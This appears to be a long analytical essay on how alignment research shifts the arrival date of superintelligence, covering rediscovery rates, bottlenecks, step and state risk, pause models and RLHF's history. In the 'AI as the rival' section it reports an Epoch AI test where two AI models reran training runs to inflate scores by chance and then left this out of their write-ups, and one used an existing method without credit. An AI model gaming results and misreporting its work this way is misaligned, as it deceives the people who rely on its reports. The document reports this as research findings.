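Steiner's count of robustness papers and his guess about the effective number of people give two values for s. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, he treats a high-quality paper's worth of work as 1/50 of the subfield. For the part that matters for superintelligence, an effective crowd of about ten suggests a share of 1/10. If these are shares of a year's work and r is 0.5, the shifts are

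1/50 × 365 days × 0.5 ≈ 4 days

1/10 × 365 days × 0.5 ≈ 18 days

So the same paper brings robustness in general forward by about four days, and the part relevant to superintelligence by about eighteen. Steiner cites the smaller number of people working on that part in reply to those who think an alignment paper can't matter when hundreds of thousands of others work on AI. Alignment researchers choose problems because they bear on very powerful AI, and few other researchers do. This makes alignment results unusually useful to anyone trying to build such AI.

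Both estimates could easily be several times too large or too small. Steiner counted papers at one conference, and if other conferences accepted a hundred more that year, the four-day estimate would fall to just over one day. He calls ten a guess, and if the right number is thirty, the eighteen-day estimate would fall to six.

Researchers' shares of the work also change when some of them get better tools. In a July 2026 piece summarised in *Notes*, published by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents have probably more than doubled individual Anthropic researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Suppose nine of the ten relevant robustness papers come from people whose output doubles, and the tenth comes from someone without these tools. That person's share falls from 1/10 to 1/19,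 and the estimated shift in arrival date falls from eighteen days to about ten.

### How strongly progress responds

A response of 0.5 means that doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 41%, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41. The response is probably below 1 in most fields, since people duplicate each other's work and compete for the same equipment, but a more precise estimate is difficult.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain what researchers would need to measure. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of capability. In the simplest version of their model, it improves at the rate

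L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where L is the amount of research labour. λ is the response of progress to effort, called r above, and β measures how much harder it gets to improve A by a given percentage as A rises. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort is λ/β. Historical growth rates therefore give the ratio of the two numbers but not λ itself.

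Even the ratio λ/β is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability, which range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to a factor of 10. If total research effort has tripled each year, roughly as fast as AI companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have grown, then λ/β is between about 0.4 and 2.1. If β is 0.5, λ is between about 0.2 and 1.05, so the eighteen-day shift could be anywhere from about one week to more than five. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to run AI systems that do research, which is an increasingly important part of the research effort.

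A project that adds people but no computing power may also speed up progress less than one that adds both. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. If the supply of computing power for experiments limits progress, a new researcher mostly waits to run experiments. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power was inconclusive.

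### When something else is the bottleneck

If robustness arrives eighteen days earlier, superintelligence arrives earlier only if robustness is the bottleneck, meaning the last prerequisite to arrive. To estimate the expected effect on superintelligence, a researcher therefore has to multiply that shift by the chance that robustness is the bottleneck. If that chance is 20%, superintelligence arrives about four days earlier in expectation.

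The next-slowest prerequisite also limits how much earlier work on robustness can make superintelligence arrive. If robustness would have been ready only a week after that prerequisite, no amount of work on robustness can bring superintelligence forward by more than a week.

Some components are only partial bottlenecks, so speeding them up shortens the whole process by less. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. It made one operation used in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster, but this reduced their total training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the time an operation takes, so the operation must have accounted for roughly 5% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a component close to its natural limit can't be improved much further.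 For example, if software already runs at half of its maximum possible efficiency, its speed can at most double.

A shift can also shrink between the discovery and the technology's arrival. Suppose a paper puts the subfield four days ahead of where it would have been, and companies then quadruple the effort going into it. With a response of 0.5, the subfield moves twice as fast and covers in two days what used to take four, so the technology arrives only two days early.

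### Waiting for someone else

The rediscovery method estimates how long other groups would have taken to find a result if the first group had never looked for it. It suits a single result that another group could find in full. If other groups would independently find the result an average of n times a year, and are equally likely to find it at any moment, the expected wait is 1/n years. That is six months if n is two and about six and a half weeks if n is eight.

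A researcher might estimate the rate by counting rivals. Eight groups that each have a one-in-four chance of succeeding in a given year make about two discoveries a year. The actual wait could still be quite different from the average, with an even chance that someone succeeds within about four months and a 14% chance that nobody does for more than a year.

Uncertainty about the rate makes the expected wait longer. If the rate is equally likely to be two or eight finds a year, the expected wait is about sixteen weeks, compared with about ten weeks at the average rate of five. A small chance that almost nobody else is looking can lengthen the wait much more. Suppose there is a 90% chance that rivals would make two finds a year, and a 10% chance that they would make one find every twenty years. The expected wait is almost two and a half years, and four-fifths of it comes from the unlikely case.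 A discovery can therefore bring a result forward by years on average, even if someone else would probably have made it within a few months.

The assumption of a constant rate often fails because rivals depend on the same prerequisites. If a result requires a new instrument or dataset, nobody finds it before that becomes available, and several groups may find it soon afterwards. A researcher can then estimate the baseline better from the date the instrument or dataset became available than from the number of rivals.

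The bottleneck discount applies to this method too, since a technique that arrives six months early won't usually bring superintelligence forward by six months. The two methods give alternative estimates of the same gain, so adding them would count it twice.

### How often rivals are close behind

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery in 1922, and critics attacked them for being vague about what counted as one, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The sociologist Robert Merton assembled 264 cases in 1961. These lists prove that simultaneous discovery happens but can't show how common it is, because nobody was listing the discoveries that only one person made.

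*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) introduced a way to produce such lists automatically. If later authors often cite two papers together in the same brackets, the two papers probably report the same idea. *How common is independent discovery?* describes the resulting 10,927 pairs of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Paired papers tend to have similar wording and to come out close together, often back to back in the same journal issue. These pairs are much better evidence than a historian's list, but they are hard to turn into a frequency for much the same reason as the list is. They also omit rivals who gave up when they saw that someone else had made the discovery first.

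Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, came closer to measuring how often teams independently reach the same result. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the data bank keeps it secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had uploaded the same molecule before any of their structures became public, so each team had finished the work without seeing another's answer.

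They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. If the winner of one of these races had never started, the result would probably have arrived no more than about six months later, because the other team had already uploaded its structure.

For the other 95% of projects, no rival was that close, but that doesn't mean the result would otherwise have taken decades. Another team might have been halfway through its experiments, and Hill and Stein found some teams that lost at this earlier stage. Those teams took 1.4 years longer between collecting their data and uploading it than teams that lost after uploading, partly because they broadened their projects once they knew that someone else had the structure. Others may have abandoned the work without leaving a trace in the data bank.

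Scientists seem to expect more competition than there is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27% on average. In the data, it was 3%. If that period lasts four months and rivals succeed at a constant rate, 27% implies an expected wait of about thirteen months for a rival's result, and 3% a wait of about eleven years. This conversion is crude because it averages a few highly contested proteins with many that nobody else wanted. Still, researchers who worry about losing a race may sincerely overestimate how replaceable they are when they defend a risky project by saying that others were about to do it.

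Structural biology differs from AI research in that each molecule has one right answer, which makes duplicates easy to recognise, and the field is secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of respondents rarely or never circulated a paper before a journal published it. AI researchers share much more, so rivals can build on each other's work but can also find out early that someone else has a head start.

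Rivals also change each other's pace. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams working on the most contested proteins uploaded their results two months sooner than teams working on less contested ones, and did significantly worse work. If one team drops out of such a race, its rivals may slow down, and a researcher who assumes they would have finished on the same date regardless will then underestimate how long the result would have taken without that team.

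Sometimes no one else is close to the same result. The matrix-multiplication exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians reduced the best proved value to 2.3755 in 1990, and no one improved on it for about twenty years. This doesn't prove that the 1990 result would have taken long to rediscover, but a rate of two discoveries a year is hard to believe in a field that moved so slowly.

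The time a group takes to copy a published result doesn't show when somebody would have tried the approach independently, because the group already knows that it works. Meta, for example, released OPT, a language model of the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3 and built to match it, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Those two years are also a poor guide to how long copying takes now, because the cost of an attempt has fallen so much. The training time needed to match GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. More groups can therefore afford to try, which raises the rediscovery rate even if the ideas are no easier to have.

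### AI as the rival

Until recently, estimating replaceability meant guessing what other people would do. Now the replacement may be an AI system, which researchers can test directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a comparable method. Neither had seen the paper describing the original, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

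Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing method, but its own technique made training much slower. At equal running times it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them.

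These failures suggest that the human authors were more than a few days ahead of the nearest AI agent. But two attempts are too few to show that the rediscovery rate is low. An AI company can run thousands of attempts, and if each has a 1% chance of success, 800 attempts a year would produce eight rediscoveries on average, or one every six and a half weeks. How far the models fell short is more informative than the number of failures. People would also have to check every attempt, since a successful write-up might look much like the misleading ones.

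Epoch also ran the task with newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it didn't credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some disappointing experiments. None of the models matched the original result, which suggests that implementing ideas was a bottleneck as well as coming up with them. But these runs don't show how quickly AI would have found the method unaided. This kind of test works only on models that haven't read about the discovery, so researchers have to keep finding new discoveries to use.

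AI made far more dramatic progress in mathematics in 2026, and by November it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The person prompting the model may not need to be an expert. In August, METR quoted Anthropic's account of an earlier result related to the hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anyone with access to the same model may now be an ambitious mathematician's closest competitor.

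Historical rates would have been a bad guide to progress on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. From 2019 to 2025, people resolved 13 of the list's 101 entries, just under two a year. At that rate, each remaining problem has about a 2% chance of being resolved per year, or an expected wait of around fifty years. But by August 2026, according to METR, mathematicians and AI models had resolved two more problems and half of a third, with AI responsible for one of the two and for the half. A fifty-year estimate made at the end of 2025 would have needed revision within months.

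METR looked for similar changes in other fields by comparing the rate of publicly reported discoveries in 2026 with the rate in earlier years. The table includes cURL, a program for transferring data; OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic; and Stockfish, a chess program.

| Kind of discovery | Earlier rate | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
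| New papers in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Improvements to Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year | No sign of acceleration |

People were reporting flaws in cURL at about eight times the 2025 rate. If the number of undiscovered flaws hadn't changed much, a flaw that would once have stayed hidden for eight years would now typically stay hidden for one. Anyone who finds such a flaw today is therefore much more replaceable than someone who found one in 2025. The count of mathematics papers is weaker evidence, because it includes work of little value.

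METR found no clear acceleration in publicly recorded improvements to algorithms. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI produced only five of the advances, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. This was surprising because algorithms are easy to score and AI companies often announce that their models have found better ones.

The ease of checking success explains part of the difference between fields. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, which it often isn't in AI research. A program can verify a formal proof by checking each step. Testing a new training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results, and in Epoch's test the models exploited the noise. But a chess program is easy to score too, so this can't be the whole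 explanation. METR suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to look for security flaws. It also thinks AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them private.

How much earlier a technology arrives depends on who is getting it. Suppose a university group publishes a training method that a leading AI company has been using in secret for a year. Publication gives every other developer the method sooner but doesn't change the leader's schedule. If the leader was going to build superintelligence first anyway, the rate at which public researchers would have rediscovered the method is the wrong one to use for estimating how much earlier superintelligence arrives.

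### How much progress fits into a month

A one-month shift in arrival means more when a field is moving quickly. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated how fast it had been falling.

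The data covered 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, and the test text was OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. It now improves by 0.013 a month, compared with less than 0.002 before. By this measure, research that brings AI forward by a month now advances it as much as research that brought it forward by seven months in 2024.

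Other measures give a smaller factor. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the progress came from later training. The flat years in pretraining therefore make the recent change look larger than it was for AI as a whole. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI took the measurements, but doubts it.

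Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one capabilities index. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and the acceleration came in April 2024, when loss was barely changing. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, but not on the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. So a month might now bring seven times as much progress as it used to, twice as much, or no more than before, depending on what matters for the technology in question.

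The shift also depends on what caused the acceleration. Suppose a discovery in 2024 put AI a month ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and AI later sped up so that the same amount of progress now takes about four days. If AI sped up because companies bought more chips and hired more people, and they would have done so on the same dates without the discovery, then the discovery brings today's models forward by only about four days.

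But if AI progress sped up because better AI does better research, every later model still arrives a month early. The discovery put the whole process a month ahead, including the point at which it began to accelerate. This feedback doesn't lengthen the shift, however fast progress becomes, and only increases the amount of progress made in that month.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without growth in staff or computing power if each one-point rise in a capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. AI was therefore probably contributing to its own progress, but not yet by enough to keep that progress accelerating without more staff or computing power.

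gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation of the OpenAI figures. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. The sevenfold figure would then exaggerate how much faster the research itself was going. It would also mean that many pretraining discoveries from 2024 sat unused until 2026. Making one of them a month earlier would have achieved nothing, like giving the shipping firm its theorem in March when the software wasn't due until September.

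When research speeds up, rediscovery also comes sooner. If AI makes every group in a field seven times as productive, a result that others would have found in six months takes them 26 days, so the discoverer's arrival shift is also 26 days. The field does as much research in those 26 days as it would have done in the six months. But a government that still needs six months to pass a law gains or loses only 26 days.

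## Putting a value on earlier or later arrival

The paper on robustness would bring superintelligence forward by about four days in expectation. Safety researchers would have four fewer days to prepare, but everyone would also spend four fewer days exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and ordinary illness, which a safe superintelligence might be able to prevent. Whether the earlier arrival is good or bad depends on how useful the extra preparation would have been and how much harm those dangers would have done in that time.

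### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom introduced the terms *step risk* and *state risk* in *Superintelligence*. People run a step risk once, at a transition such as the launch of the first superintelligence. A state risk, such as the yearly chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, lasts for as long as they stay in some condition. Waiting adds state risk, but it reduces step risk if people use the time to prepare.

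Let r be the yearly state risk, and p(T) the step risk if superintelligence arrives after T years. If a safe superintelligence would put an end to the state risk, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − r)^T × (1 − p(T))

Suppose r is 0.1% and the step risk today is 10%, so launching now gives a 90% chance of survival. If a year's delay cuts the step risk to 9%, the chance rises to 0.999 × 0.91, or 90.9%, and the delay pays. If it cuts the step risk only to 9.95%, the chance falls to 89.96%, and it would have been better not to wait. In general, another year's delay pays when

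p(T) − p(T + 1) > r × (1 − p(T + 1))

which here requires a cut of about 0.09 percentage points.

If a year's delay is worth 0.9 percentage points, arriving four days early loses about 0.01 points, or one chance in 10,000. The robustness paper is then worth writing only if it makes superintelligence safer by at least that much. In the second case, arriving early is a benefit, but only of about one chance in 230,000.

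The best delay can be long, but it is usually finite. If the state risk is 0.1% a year and the step risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best delay is 22 years, by which time the step risk is about 1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the best delay is one year.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated how delaying superintelligence would change the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing one, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The figures for state risks, which a delay would prolong, came from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. It puts nuclear war and climate change at about one chance in 1,000 per century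 each, and all natural risks together at one in 10,000. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics included, the total is about 0.003% a year. By these estimates, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

On these figures, people could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk. McAleese doesn't recommend waiting that long, because other inventions will bring step risks too. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If a safe superintelligence arrived first, it could help people survive these other dangers. McAleese therefore thinks hastening superintelligence might reduce total risk if the other dangers are larger than the danger from AI or are growing.

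But 8% over a century averages only 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the risk reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. A short delay would still reduce total risk unless that estimate is more than ten times too high or most of the other risk falls in the next few years. The estimate could easily be too high, since McAleese calls it very uncertain and hopes only that it is within a factor of ten of the true value.

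### Whose lives count

The survival formula ignores people who die of ordinary causes while humanity waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He also assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

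Waiting can still be better than launching at once. Suppose the risk falls at a continuous rate k per year. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today do best if the launch comes as soon as the risk is down to

34 / (35 + 1400k)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% of its current value each year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. The launch should then wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so a launch with a 50% risk should go ahead immediately. The threshold is so high because the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting and would lose a possible 1,400 years of life by dying.

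For the same problem, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and a state risk of 0.1%, the survival formula gives a best delay of 29 years instead of eight months. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, about half of the people alive today would die in that time. Both calculations assume AI becomes safer at the same rate, but the survival formula gives no weight to those deaths, while the calculation that gives eight months leaves out future generations. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk.

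Even for people who count only existing lives, the best delay depends on how they value additional years. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Best delay if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | None |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29 years |
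| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | None |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, instead of 35 times as much, so people have less reason to gamble on it. But if life after the launch would be far better, discounting gives people more reason to gamble, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

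People alive today also differ in what they stand to gain. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to favour an earlier date. But if living past about 70 adds little to a life, as some people believe, the young have far more to lose than the old, and the same policy would favour a later date. Bostrom rejects that belief, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

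Many readers objected to leaving out future generations. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. The 97% limit does imply this. If a medieval king had been offered a gamble with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone, the simple calculation would have favoured taking it, and if he had, probably nobody would be alive today.

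Another commenter replied that most people do care mainly about people who already exist, such as their family and friends. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the standard as a complete view, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. That seems right. The deaths of people now alive count against delay, and McAleese's calculation leaves them out, but they can't be the only thing that matters when the alternative is extinction.

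Häggström defended Bostrom's remark about the Fields Medal in 2014, but he is much less sympathetic this time. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

The choice of standard also affects who is likely to take risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed state risk, which accumulates while we wait, against step risk, the one-time risk of deploying AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a step risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. That would put some developers in the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe.

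Bostrom warns that his results don't imply any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes, or become permanent. His calculations can help someone judge whether a delay would be desirable if it worked as intended, but not whether a given attempt to cause one would be desirable.

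### Bringing everything forward

The cases so far change only when superintelligence arrives and leave everything else on schedule. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord considers what would happen if all progress, including moral and political progress, came a year sooner. Ord points out that whether this would be good depends on what eventually ends humanity. Economists usually assume it would be good, because life tends to improve and people would reach each improvement earlier.

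Suppose humanity has five years left, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, for a total of 15. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year changes those values to 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if people will destroy themselves with a technology they discover at the end of the fifth year, advancing progress also brings that discovery forward a year. They then get 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, because they lose the first year without gaining another at the end. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

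Ord argues that historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle which kind of ending is more likely, because even if progress has improved every year so far, it may also be bringing the last year closer. He doesn't try to settle the question himself, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad on balance.

A commenter on *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* noted that the argument seems to rely on a discount rate of zero. If each year in the example counts for 10% less than the year before, the version that ends in self-destruction becomes slightly better with faster progress (11.6, compared with 11.4 without it). Ord answers that the benefit then comes purely from impatience, at the expense of the people who live last. Discounting later years because humanity may not survive to see them would be more reasonable, but that is a reason to estimate the risk of extinction,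 which Ord wants people to do anyway.

The effect of bringing superintelligence forward depends on whether safety research comes forward too. If superintelligence arrives a year early and safety research doesn't, people face the step risk with one less year of preparation. If both arrive a year early, the step risk is unchanged, and people avoid a year of natural dangers such as asteroids. On Ord's estimates, that year's natural risk is only about one in a million.

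Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines the value of a change as the area between two curves, one showing how well humanity does over time with the change and the other without it. This helps in judging research that speeds up all science equally, such as a better general-purpose research tool. Such a tool shifts the whole curve earlier without changing the order of discoveries. Research that advances only safety can change the curve's shape or how long it lasts. Ord adds that if advancing everything is bad but advancing some parts is good, advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse.

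### Waiting to find out

Delay can be valuable even if a technology never becomes safer, because people may learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of being worth 10 to society and a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −100, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Using it now has an expected value of 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. Suppose waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 9 but reveal whether the technology is safe. People could then use it only if it was safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 9, or 8.55.

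If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, and the value falls from 4.5 to 3.55. They would do better to try it on a small scale first.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who has to allow for both kinds of learning. The regulator can't observe everything the firm knows, and the firm may care too little about harm to others. If the firm in the example suffered only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, using the technology now would be worth 9 to it and waiting would be worth 8.55, so it would use the technology immediately.

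Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that changes as evidence comes in. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if the decision were entirely its own, and forbids the firm to go faster. A firm that knows more than the regulator may choose to go slower, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well if it does. Of the rules they consider, this one gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however it weighs the harm within the range they allow.

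They add that slow expansion also gives people time to reduce the harm, and that their result still holds in that case. But their model has only one firm, and the regulator can enforce the limit perfectly. Working out how fast is too fast for AI would also require an estimate, which the model doesn't provide, of how much protection safety research provides in a month.

### When slowing down adds risk

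*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much depends on this estimate. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In this scenario, the state risk comes from time spent with a powerful model, and the step risk comes from training a stronger one.

The paper adds up danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A short pause reduces H, per month, by

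m × A − w

where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from keeping the current model in use for a month. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. If development later continues exactly as it would have done, a one-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By month 16 a pause makes things worse, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little later danger left to prevent.

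If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and this kind of pause only adds risk. A permanent cap on computing power for capabilities research also adds risk in that case. In the scenario, a cap that delays the end of development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making the company use older models for its research raises it by 16.8 percentage points.

A regulator could instead limit the monthly risk and let the company take as long as it needs. This delays development by up to a year if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, by 25 months if it is half as productive, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Across ten versions of the scenario with different assumptions about safety research, the limit's effect on the chance of catastrophe ranges from a fall of 74 percentage points to a rise of 24. Judging whether slower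 AI is safer therefore requires evidence about safety research at least as much as evidence about AI.

These models also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom, like Christiano, expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have advanced systems to study. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause. In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. Safety research cuts that risk by 5% a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year. If the date of AGI is fixed, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If developers could get AGI immediately, doing so and then waiting 1.3 years would be even better for the people Bostrom counts.

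In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an early pause is usually better. If safety research stays equally productive and its results remain useful, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. But if research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn early on stops being useful, the best time to start is just after month nine, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Researchers could test part of the difference between these assumptions now by checking how well safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

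### Slowing down while a rival catches up

A country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival, just as a cautious company may. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

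The leader can use those months for safety research. But some rules that make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe make it more likely that one of the two countries will. In the model, a limit on monthly risk has this effect because it slows the leader most near the end, when both countries may have very powerful AI and the follower is still racing. A delay can therefore do harm if only the most careful country observes it, even if it would be worth having if everyone did.

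If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each may be tempted to continue in secret. The agreement holds as long as the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating is no greater for either country than its gain from cooperating. Inspections must become stricter over time because both countries' computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused, but after two years it would need less than six. In the main example, the agreement can last almost 19 months.

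The agreement can last more than 25 months if both sides also do safety research that the other can verify, and almost 32 months if inspections cost half as much. If inspections cost twice as much, the agreement can't work even at the start. These durations depend on assumed values for what each country wants, so they are less reliable than the explanation of why the agreement weakens. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, nearly twice as long as the longest of these durations.

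## The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is Steiner's main example of dual-use alignment research, and the one people have argued about most openly when estimating effects on the arrival of powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, thinks his part in it brought that arrival forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that ChatGPT alone brought the arrival forward by two to four months, and that at least half of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF.

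### What RLHF was for

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained model named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training named Bush and gave the dates of his two terms.

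Developers can do this further training by imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, and the model learns to produce similar ones. In RLHF, people instead compare answers that the model has written. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is usually

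1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it writes answers with high scores. People don't have to put what they want into words, as TIME (2023) explained in an interview with Christiano. They only have to recognise it.

Christiano told TIME that robotics researchers had already worked on learning goals from people, mostly in simpler settings. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. He joined OpenAI in 2017, and his first project there taught simulated robots and game-playing programs goals that are hard to define. A language-model prototype that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving got the method working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to put the results into OpenAI's products.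 Christiano left at the start of 2021.

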